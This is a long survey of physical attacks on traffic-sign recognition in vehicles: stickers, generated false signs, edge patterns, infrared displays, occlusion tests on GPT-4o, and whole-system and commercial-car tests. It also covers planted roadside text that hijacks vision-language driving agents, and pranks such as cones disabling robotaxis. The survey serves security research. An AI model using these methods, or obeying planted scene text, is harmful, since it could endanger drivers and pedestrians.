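| Feature removed | Detector reports a stop sign | People see a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
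| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

Removing the word "STOP" hurt human recognition more than removing any other single feature, but it hurt the detector's recognition least. A picture with the colour and outline of a stop sign but no readable word can therefore fool many detectors, which have probably all learned to rely on those two features. Relying on them helps when snow or dirt covers the lettering, so training detectors to require the word could make a car worse at recognising ordinary damaged signs.

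In the user study, only 41% of volunteers thought the DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life, although this was about three times the figure for the pixel-based attacks. DiffSign also worked against the sign displays in commercial cars, a different kind of test from running a known detector on video.

### A thin border

Most patches cover the numbers or symbols on a sign, where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead confined the pattern to a narrow band along the sign's edge, covering less than 10% of the image on average. They searched for patterns that would cause a misreading, penalising colours and textures that differed from the rest of the sign.

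The researchers first added the border digitally to pictures of 53 kinds of Chinese sign. The highest misreading rate for each of the four classifiers they attacked was between 80% and 92%. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The classifier used to design the border misread 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three misread 43% to 52%.

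A sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 75-centimetre road sign does at about 5 metres. The attack already succeeded less often as distance increased within this range, so there is little reason to expect the border to work at 25 metres, where it would cover very few pixels. The researchers also cropped every photograph before classifying it, a step that Lu and colleagues had criticised eight years earlier. They based their claim that people would overlook the border on mathematical measures of image similarity, and left a test with human viewers for later. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a threat on the road, though it is good evidence that classifiers depend on the edges of signs.

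### Light that only the camera can see

Many camera sensors respond to infrared light just beyond what people can see. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) exploited this by mounting a small spinning display in front of a sign. Its moving lights draw a shape, such as a bright disc, in the camera image, while a person sees only the sign behind an almost transparent blur. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely when a chosen vehicle approaches.

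The researchers tested 12 models, ten classifiers and two detectors, on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. They filmed from fixed distances between 5 and 20 metres. The table shows how often six of the models misread or missed the stop sign when the display showed a full disc.

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
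| ConvNeXt small, trained on German signs | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, trained on German signs | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base, trained on German signs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| YOLO11 (detector) | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging these results would tell us very little, because they depend almost entirely on the model and the distance. Several models read the signs correctly again at 5 metres, but that is too late for a car travelling at 30 mph. Nearly all the models read the signs correctly when the lights were off and the display was still spinning, so the errors were caused by the light rather than the object in front of the sign.

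The attacker has little control over what the car reads instead. The usual misreading was "no vehicles", a sign that closes a road to traffic, which might make a car stop instead of driving through the junction. The attack also works only if the camera lacks an infrared-blocking filter and keeps each exposure open long enough to capture a full turn of the display. Bright daylight makes exposures too short, so the method is limited to dusk, night and dim places. When the researchers put such a filter on the same camera, the classifiers they checked read every image correctly.

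Kühr and colleagues also drove a car towards the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park, starting 30 metres away and travelling at no more than 10 km/h. Over five runs with seven classifiers, the share of misread images ranged from 23% to 98%. Unlike a projector across the street, the display must stay attached to the sign, so switching it off does not remove the evidence.

### What a share of images leaves out

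All of these experiments report success as a share of images, but the tests behind the percentages differ greatly.

| Attack | Task for the software | Range tested | Signs in the main physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers (Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) | Classify a cropped sign | 1.5–12 m stationary; drive-by from about 75 m | Stop, right turn |
| Heavily altered face (Lu and colleagues, December 2017) | Find the sign in a scene | Drive-by, sorted into far, medium and near | Stop |
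| Posters and stickers (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) | Find the sign in a scene | Up to 9 m | Stop |
| Generated pictures (DiffSign) | Find a false sign in a scene | Up to 30 m | Stop, 5 km/h |
| Borders (Ji and colleagues) | Classify a cropped sign | 0.5–1.5 m, A4 prints | Many Chinese signs |
| Infrared display (Kühr and colleagues) | Mostly classify; two detectors | 5–20 m stationary; slow approach from 30 m | Stop, 30 km/h |

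A driving system acts on a series of images, so the order of the misses matters as well as their number. Apollo's tracker, for example, needs four detections in a row to register a sign. The outdoor stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of images. If a car had 15 images at that miss rate and the misses fell at random, it would get four detections in a row only about 14% of the time, and the attack would usually succeed. If the misses all came at the start of the approach, the car would detect the sign in each of the last five images and register it every time.

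Misses are unlikely to be random, because neighbouring images show the sign from nearly the same distance and in the same light. Results broken down by distance, as for the infrared display, are therefore much more useful than one overall percentage. An appearing attack needs only a short run of detections, so even the 47.8% that DiffSign achieved at night could be enough.

All the models in the table are research models that either have public weights or were trained by the researchers themselves. Commercial sign readers may be harder or easier to fool. Most of the tests use stop signs and speed limit signs, but in the closed-road example, the sign worth hiding was a detour sign. The physical tests also treat each sign separately, so they provide no evidence about attacks that hide several signs in sequence.

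### Covering the sign

Covering part of a sign takes no special design, so the main question is how much of the sign a model needs to see. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by drawing opaque rectangles over pictures of 30 British road signs, leaving between 100% and 10% of the sign visible. Some rectangles were in random positions, like a branch or a parked van, and others rose from the bottom edge, like a vehicle directly in front. They then asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, to explain what each sign meant. Such models take images and text together and can read words in a scene.

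The researchers ran the model three times in each of four set-ups, producing 4,680 answers. They used GPT-4o again to score each answer out of 10 against a reference description. A stricter check tested only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts.

| Part of the sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Answers scoring above 7 that also passed the strict check |
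|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

(Both columns are shares of all answers at that level of visibility.)

The share of good answers fell as soon as the rectangles appeared, and it dropped by more than half when they covered half of the sign. The largest drop came as the visible part shrank from 50% to 30%, after which few good answers remained. Covering a sign from the bottom at first reduced good answers less than placing a block at random, because the text and symbols near the top stayed visible.

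The starting point of 60% is low because the task is difficult and the older model is limited. Some of the signs carry detailed rules, such as hours when stopping is forbidden, and an answer could lose marks for leaving out a detail. The strict check was probably too strict, since one of the researchers reviewed 49 answers and accepted 17 that the check had rejected. A stop sign might remain recognisable with more of it covered because its outline is unique. A newer model might also do better.

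The experiment was also easier than reading signs on a road, because the model received a picture of a sign and a question about it and did not have to find the sign first. A car has to detect the sign among everything else in view, often when it is only a few dozen pixels wide. If only a tenth of the sign is visible, the detector may miss it.

Partial covering can also be worse than complete covering. Among the few answers that scored above 7 with 30% or less of the sign visible, more than half failed the strict check. The model gave plausible explanations that did not quite match the sign. A confident wrong reading of a half-covered speed limit could be more dangerous than no reading, because a car that reads no sign can still follow the previous limit or its map.

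The table's results for random rectangles estimate the effect of chance obstruction. An attacker can choose which part of the sign to cover, so the same covered area could do more harm than the table suggests. In the infrared experiments at 10 metres, the display made ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in every image when the display's position was chosen by simulation, but in only about 5% of images when the researchers deliberately chose a poor position.

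A shadow darkens part of a sign but leaves its shapes in place, so a better model could still read it. Leaves and packed snow remove the information they cover, and dirt can do either, depending on its thickness. Experiments often imitate these effects while searching for a version that causes an error, as in the study that added snow-like cover to sign pictures step by step. Ji and colleagues compared their border with an attack that places an artificial shadow on the sign, and on one classifier the two succeeded about equally often. This shows that a shadow can cause a misreading, but not that shadows commonly do. A real shadow also moves with the sun and may lie in the harmful position for only a few minutes.

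### Written orders

The attacks described so far make a vehicle misread a sign or fail to read it. Some driving agents now use vision-language models to interpret a scene and choose what to do, which makes another kind of attack possible. An attacker can place a written instruction in the camera's view, and the model reads it correctly and follows it.

*CHAI* (2025), short for command hijacking against embodied AI, presents an attack that searches for wording a vision-language model is likely to follow and places it in the scene on what looks like a sign. The tests covered agents that drive cars, land drones and track objects from the air, as well as a small robotic vehicle in the real world. The planted text changed the driving agent's decision in most trials and also redirected the robotic vehicle. Because these were research agents, the results are evidence of a weakness in using vision-language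 models to drive, but they don't show how often a planted sign would mislead a car on sale.

An adversarial sticker that makes a model read "stop" as "45" exploits a fault in recognition, and a model that saw signs as people do would not make the mistake. With planted text, the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as if they came from someone entitled to direct the vehicle. Better recognition does not help and may make the problem worse, since a model that can read small or untidy writing can receive more instructions from strangers.

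An attacker also needs to know less about the model to plant text than to design a pixel pattern. The text's effect depends on its meaning, which stays the same as the car approaches and the light changes, as long as the words remain readable. The attack loses some stealth because people can read the words too, but a human driver who passes a board with an instruction for vehicles to turn left into a car park will probably ignore it and may not think of it as an attack.

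A driving agent cannot ignore all writing, because it has to obey written road signs. A "road closed" board may be genuine even if a worker put it up that morning and no map records it. People judge such a board by its form, its position and whether it makes sense with the cones and barriers around it. The agent has to make the same judgement, and an attacker who copies an official sign closely enough can fool people too.

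## Whole-system tests and tests on commercial cars

A car can still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in most images, because its tracker needs only a few detections in a row before the car has to start braking. Researchers therefore distinguish component-level success (fooling the sign detector) from system-level success (making the whole vehicle misbehave, for example by driving over the stop line). The percentages from the physical experiments measure only component-level success.

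### High miss rates without missed stops

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether strong published hiding attacks make a car run a stop sign. They tried attacks developed by three research groups on four detectors, printing the altered signs at full size and standing them beside a road. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them at each distance.

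The researchers fed these measurements into a simulated car with a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The simulator reported the stop sign correctly in every image, without showing the altered signs to the simulated camera, and the researchers then deleted some of these reports at random to match the measured miss rate. For example, if the real detector had missed the sign in 60% of images at some distance, they deleted 60% of the reports at that distance.

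The researchers ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs. The miss rates in the table are averages over nine distance ranges, and the rates for unaltered signs are derived from the detection rates in the paper.

| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Unaltered sign missed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
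| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros cover only the speeds at which the car also stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, which were 25 mph with YOLO v2 and 25 and 30 mph with YOLO v3.

The highest miss rate, 71.2%, is a poor measure of the attack's effect. YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and the average counts all of those distances as successes for the attacker. The stickers added only about five percentage points to the miss rate.

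The other attacks failed because they were weak just before the point where the car has to brake. At 30 mph, that point is about 15 metres before the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered by Zhao and colleagues in 90.4% of images. The car takes about seven images over those five metres. Four detections in a row are enough for Apollo's tracker to accept the sign, and if the misses fall at random, there is an 86% chance of that happening in this stretch alone.

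The zero violation rates also depend on how hard the car can brake. At 35 mph, with braking limited to the gentler 3.4 m/s², the attack by Jia and colleagues on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Ten runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one that worked 10% of the time would still have a 35% chance of failing in all ten.

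### Designing the attack around the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for how often the sign appears at each size in a car's images. Earlier designers had treated all sizes as equally common. But a sign grows slowly in the image while it is far away and quickly at the end, so a car at constant speed takes most of its images while the sign is still small. The new designs also concentrated on the distances between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car has to brake.

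| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The overall miss rate rose much less; for example, it went from 41% to 62% for YOLO v5. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower overall miss rate than the original attack on YOLO v2, but it caused a violation in every run at 35 mph.

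The attacks worked better at higher speeds because a faster car must detect the sign from farther away to stop in time, and the sign looks smaller at that distance. At 25 mph, the car can still stop if it detects the sign at 10 to 15 metres, and YOLO v5 usually did. The 10% in the table comes from another variant of the pattern that was stronger at close range.

Attacks that fooled a detector sometimes affected the whole car without being redesigned. In the same simulator, an earlier group's patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs on average. The redesigned version raised the rate to 82%.

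All of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector. Deleting detections at random is another simplification, since real misses tend to cluster. Clustered misses could make a tracker drop a sign that it would have kept if the misses had been scattered, while clustered detections could make it register a sign early. A real car's violation rates might therefore be higher or lower.

### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

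Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to study commercial sign readers. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but named five models that include all four: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs, and one read both.

The researchers chose the hiding attacks by the same three groups because these had worked in the physical world on detectors they were not designed for. None of the groups had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the groups' advice. They designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two detectors and five sign-reading functions across the four cars gave 30 combinations.

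The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect even an unaltered one, and drove past at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it, which meant before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign, when these cars normally show a new limit.

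Without an attack, the cars displayed the right sign every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two hid the stop sign in all three runs on the car that could read both kinds of sign. These were the attack by Eykholt and colleagues designed on Faster R-CNN and the attack by Zhao and colleagues designed on YOLO v5. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

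The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Part of this gap arises because the original papers counted images on research detectors, while the new study counted whole drives in a car. Even so, the gap is large, particularly for one attack whose success rate fell from 89.8% to zero.

The 6.67% success rate is not very informative for someone who owns one of these cars, because an attacker needs only one pattern that works and can try several if they have access to the same model of car. Two of the six patterns tried on the vulnerable stop-sign function worked every time, and none of the 24 tried on the other four functions worked. The researchers could not explain why the stop-sign function was easier to fool than many research detectors, but they suggested that the manufacturer might have tuned it to avoid false alarms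 or might be slow to adopt newer detection models.

They added up the sales of the five brands and estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they tested only one model per brand, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers then looked for a feature of commercial cars that could explain the low success rate. They parked each car, displayed a sign by the roadside ahead for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove the car past where the sign had stood.

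Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute. In the speed limit tests, the new limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot. In the stop sign test, the display kept showing the sign until the car had passed. The fourth car, which recognized only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory in any test, even after only 20 seconds.

With sign memory, which the paper calls spatial memorization, the car stores a detected sign until it has passed it. An ordinary tracker drops an object after a set time, usually three seconds at most. A car with sign memory that stops in a queue for a minute will still have the stop sign ahead stored.

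A car that shows a new speed limit only when it passes the sign needs some memory, because it reads the sign beforehand. The test showed how long this memory lasts. The evidence on stop signs comes from two cars, only one of which remembered them.

The results from these two cars count against memory as the explanation for the failed attacks. The car that did not keep stop signs in memory resisted all six patterns, while two of the six fooled the car that did. Memory could not have protected the first car, so its detector was probably hard to fool with these patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory might be one major factor.

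### How memory changes the odds

Memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. Divide the approach into m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and suppose the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, because the car will remember the sign if it registers it even once. If the stretches are independent, the probability of this is

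x^m.

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails in every stretch, so its probability of success is

1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%, and an appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. A conventional average over images would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

| Success in each stretch | Hiding, 2 stretches | Hiding, 5 stretches | Appearing, 2 stretches | Appearing, 5 stretches |
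|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 19% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 75% | 97% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The researchers chose two to five stretches because one second was enough for the cars to memorise a sign, and a sign is normally in view for at least two to five seconds. The number of stretches is

m = d ÷ (v × t),

where d is the distance from which the car can detect an unaltered sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to register one. A faster car gets fewer chances. This matters for the car-park tests, because 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If t is one second and an attack hides the sign in 90% of stretches, it succeeds 10% of the time over 22 stretches and 66% of the time over 4. By the researchers' own formula, therefore, the slow tests were much harder for the attacker than ordinary driving would be.

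Wang and colleagues also applied the formulas to new outdoor measurements of the stop-sign attacks. On six research detectors that the attacks were not designed for, the signs went undetected in 39.1% of images on average, but the estimated chance of hiding a sign from a car with memory was only 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues had designed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, so the two can be compared directly. On those six detectors, the estimated chance of success was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the estimates were 45.1% and 87.6%. The hiding attack had the higher conventional average in both cases.

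### Two doubts about the formulas

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. In practice, the car, the pattern and the light stay the same throughout an approach, so the attack may work in every stretch if the detector cannot recognise a sign with that pattern, or in none if the detector is immune. In the extreme case, where the attack works in every stretch of half the approaches and in no stretch of the other half, hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time, however many stretches there were. The success rates of real attacks probably lie between this 50% and the 3% and 97% of the independent case.

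Success in the car tests seems to have depended on the combination of pattern, sign and car, and hardly at all on luck during the approach. If every run had had an independent 6.67% chance of success, about five or six of the 30 combinations should have worked in some runs and failed in others, but none did. An attacker who finds a pattern that works on a particular car might therefore be able to rely on it.

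The formulas also don't account for braking. The hiding formula counts a sign as found even if the car detects it only in the last few metres, which is soon enough for a dashboard display but too late for a car that has to stop. In the newer measurements of Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack, the detector it was designed for missed the sign in 99% to 100% of images between 15 and 30 metres, but in only 57% between 5 and 10 metres. The formula gives the attack a 45.1% chance of success. But a car at 30 mph has to start braking at least 15 metres from the sign, so the pattern would probably make it run the stop sign far more often than 45.1% of the time.

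An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, but early enough for the car to react. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* compared DiffSign, its attack based on generated pictures, with three older designs in a simulated full system. DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older designs never did. The researchers attribute this mainly to range. A detector found DiffSign's false stop sign from as far as 30 metres, but found the older pattern by Zhao and colleagues only from about 15.

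For an altering attack, the effect of memory depends on whether the car replaces its first reading of a sign with later ones, which the tests did not examine. A car may read an altered speed limit sign correctly from far away and wrongly from nearby. It would then adopt the wrong limit if it uses the latest reading, and the correct limit if it keeps the first.

### Earlier tests on single cars

Two older tests had more success than the study of four cars, partly because the attackers could choose what to try. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) tested printed speed limit signs on an unnamed production car. The team worked at Harman, a car-electronics supplier, and used a test track in Israel's Negev desert.

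The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on a car whose software they could not inspect, so they screened about 1,500 before printing any. They showed the designs on a television screen to a classifier other than the one used to create them, and about 100 fooled it from more than 90% of viewing positions. They picked a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

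About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so in almost every lap. This rate applies to screened patterns, so it is a poor guide to how often an unscreened one would work. But it shows that an attacker can improve the odds considerably without testing every design on the car. The speeds were also much more realistic than 5 mph.

The 40% success rate includes signs that made the car display the wrong speed limit, as intended, and signs that made its sign reader freeze for about a minute. The researchers counted it as a failure when the car displayed nothing, although that would have been a success if the aim had been to hide the sign. They recorded only the sign reader's output and did not test whether the car changed its speed.

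In 2020, the security company McAfee published a test in which an altered sign did change a car's speed. Its researchers changed a 35 mph sign so slightly that many people who saw it did not notice. The Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car took the misread limit as its target speed and began to accelerate. The testers braked well before it reached 85 mph.

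McAfee started with a set of stickers that had fooled its own classifier and removed them until only one small change was left. That classifier had performed well against stickers in random places, but far less was enough to fool the commercial camera. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for most of their combinations, where patterns that fooled research detectors had no effect on the cars. How well an attack transfers depends on the pair of systems, and neither commercial nor research models are consistently harder to fool.

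The acceleration depended on a particular cruise-control feature and on the driver switching it on and not braking. McAfee described its work as "highly academic at this time". Its researchers also briefly tested a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera, which the altered sign did not fool. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports that Tesla did not intend to fix the older cars, and that Mobileye said a person could have misread the sign too. Mobileye's point is partly fair, because the change made one digit look more like another. But a person would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road, whereas the cruise control sped the car up. Fortune (2020) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, considered the weakness common to the advanced systems behind self-driving cars and not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

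### Commercial tests since the four-car study

Two studies from November 2025 had much higher success rates on production cars. The DiffSign researchers tested their false signs on cars from two leading brands. The targets were a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a "children crossing" sign. The researchers placed the false signs in front of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each case, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its sign memory was clear.

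The false signs appeared on the displays in 97% of runs. The formulas predict this for an appearing attack, but DiffSign also transfers between detectors much better than older patterns, so the result doesn't show how much memory contributed. A false limit on the display may or may not affect the car's speed. In a car that only informs the driver, a 5 km/h limit on an ordinary road would look like an obvious mistake.

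In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested patches that match the colour of the sign by day and reflect a car's headlights back at it by night, which changes what the camera sees. At least 60% of attacks succeeded against the sign readers of a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. In a survey, people rated the altered signs almost as natural as ordinary ones, and much more natural than signs with earlier kinds of sticker.

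This result weakens any general conclusion drawn from the 6.67% figure. Wang and colleagues tested three older attacks, all on sunny afternoons. Tsuruoka and colleagues designed their reflective patches by modelling how the reflection changes the light reaching the camera. Neither study tested the other's attack on its own cars, so it is unclear whether the results differ because of the night-time conditions, the new type of attack or the choice of cars. The safest conclusion is that many older printed patterns fail on many current cars in daylight, and that some newer attacks do not.

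Almost all of these tests check only what the dashboard displays. The program that shows a sign there may not be the one that drives the car, especially in a car with an end-to-end driving network. An attack might therefore remove the icon without changing how the car drives, or change the planned path without visibly affecting the display.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on small robot cars that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network chose a target point on the track from each camera image, and a simple controller steered towards it. The cars had no tracker or planner to smooth out errors, so a perception error could affect the steering directly. Projecting false lane lines onto the floor made the steering deviate from normal by more than a third of the amount caused by overwriting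 the steering commands.

The study has little relevance to road signs, because the track had none and most of its other attacks assumed that the attacker already had access to the robot's software. However, its projected lines show that an attack from outside the software can change how a real machine moves. A commercial car has more stages between camera and wheels, so the effect would not be the same size.

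### Covering the sign before the car arrives

Sign memory is a serious obstacle for a pattern that works only most of the time. If the pattern fails for a single second while the car still has room to brake, the car detects the sign and remembers it, and hiding the sign afterwards has no effect. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of images can therefore fail against a car with sign memory.

If, however, someone covers a sign completely before the car comes within sight of it, the attack succeeds in every stretch. Then x = 1, and 1^m is 1 for any number of stretches. Memory doesn't help because it can only preserve a detection, and the car never makes one. The result also doesn't depend on the independence assumption, because no chance is involved.

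A car's memory of signs it has seen limits when an attacker can act. In the test with the parked cars, the sign disappeared after one second in view, and three of the four cars were unaffected. Someone who covers a sign while such a car is approaching is probably too late. An iterative adversary who waits to see which way the car turns therefore has to reach the next sign before the car can see it.

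The cover also has to hide the sign along the car's whole approach. A branch moving in the wind, or a van that blocks the view from only part of the road, could expose the sign for the second the car needs to detect it.

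## Records from public roads

As of December 2026, news reports and public incident databases do not appear to contain a case of anyone hiding, altering or planting a road sign to endanger a self-driving car outside a test. The nearest cases are pranks and protests. An attack could still have happened, since covering a sign requires no technical skill. Federal crash files in the United States could contain an unreported case, because many are public only in redacted form.

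A search for stop signs in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, returns a copy of IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), which describes Eykholt and colleagues' laboratory work with stickers on signs. The database's editors have used this article as an example of something that is not an incident, because "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited". They file such reports as "issues", which the database defines as alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

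Another article in the AI Incident Database covers McAfee's test of an altered speed limit sign. It also mentions "hackers" who used stickers on the road to make a Tesla veer into the wrong lane, but they were security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. A count of attacks based on entries that mention altered signs would therefore include experiments.

### Pranks and protests

In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stood beside a road in a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that a Waymo car stopped, then drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that the car might have stopped for a pedestrian about to step into the road. Carscoops reports that when Carr tried again from the sidewalk, the car still stopped, though only some of the time at night.

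The car drove on when the man hid the stop sign on his T-shirt, which is the best evidence that the picture mattered. A few video clips can't show how often the trick works. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, classes the case as a hazard because it caused no harm. Cars also need to respond to some signs attached to people, because crossing guards and road workers hold real stop signs. A car that ignored all such signs would sometimes drive into schoolchildren crossing the road.

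In 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel used traffic cones to protest the expansion of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video in which the group showed that a cone on the hood disables the car. On 8 July, a reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles on their fourth night out that week. They gathered at about 9:30 pm and had reached their third target by 10:40.

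The cones stopped the cars. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was, and attributes dozens of such incidents to the group. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the cars stayed stuck until a technician reset them. The protest did not achieve its political aim, as California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 in August to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

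A man in Denver has been trapping Waymo cars with traffic cones since the company began service there in September 2026. He pulls his Toyota in front of a Waymo, sets out cones that the car treats as the edge of a no-go zone, and throws eggs at it (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Police attribute about 30 incidents to him (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). His motive is unclear, although his car is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, and the city is looking for another legal way to stop him.

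The Denver man works from the roadside and can see how each car responds, a combination that none of the six published attacks compared earlier had. But he and the San Francisco group wanted the cars to stop, and a cautious car stops when it is unsure. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told the radio reporters in 2023 that developers make these cars very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. Success at stopping a car is therefore weak evidence that the same people could make one drive through a stop sign. The Denver cones also resemble planted text, because the car reads them correctly and follows directions from someone with no right to give them.

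Designed patterns have also been tested outside the laboratory for a different purpose. In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen and the video company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside Flock surveillance camera. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the pattern is meant to stop the camera's software from recognising the car, so that people can avoid automated tracking. Swearingen said that the test proved the pattern effective, and that his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. The video had not been released when TechSpot reported the test, so his statement was the only evidence for the result on the Flock camera. Because the target was a fixed surveillance camera, even a complete success would reveal little about cars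 that read signs.

### When a stop sign falls and people are driving

Human drivers also depend on signs that people can remove. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove without stopping into a rural junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the stop sign was lying beside the road. A truck with the right of way hit their car and killed all three.

Police charged three young housemates, who admitted stealing about 20 signs in the area but denied touching this one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in May 1997. The Los Angeles Times article *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) describes the case as probably the first in the United States in which sign vandalism led to a conviction for several deaths. According to The Spokesman-Review, the judge said at the sentencing that he did not believe they had pulled up signs to kill anyone. He sentenced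 each of them to 15 years.

The Florida District Court of Appeal (2001) reversed the convictions in what it called an "extremely close case" because of the prosecutor's remarks in her closing argument, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges two months later. The National Registry of Exonerations records that several witnesses had seen the sign down days before the crash. Another witness saw a truck backing towards the sign the day before the crash, and found the sign on the ground when he returned after lunch. The case shows that a missing stop sign can lead to deaths, but it does not show that vandals removed the sign, because nobody established what brought it down.

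At least 11 people who testified at the trial had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, and none of them had reported it. An attacker might therefore need little stealth, since a sign can lie in plain view for a day or more before anyone repairs it. A public defender pointed out that other drivers had gone through the junction unharmed, as one would expect if cross traffic was rare.

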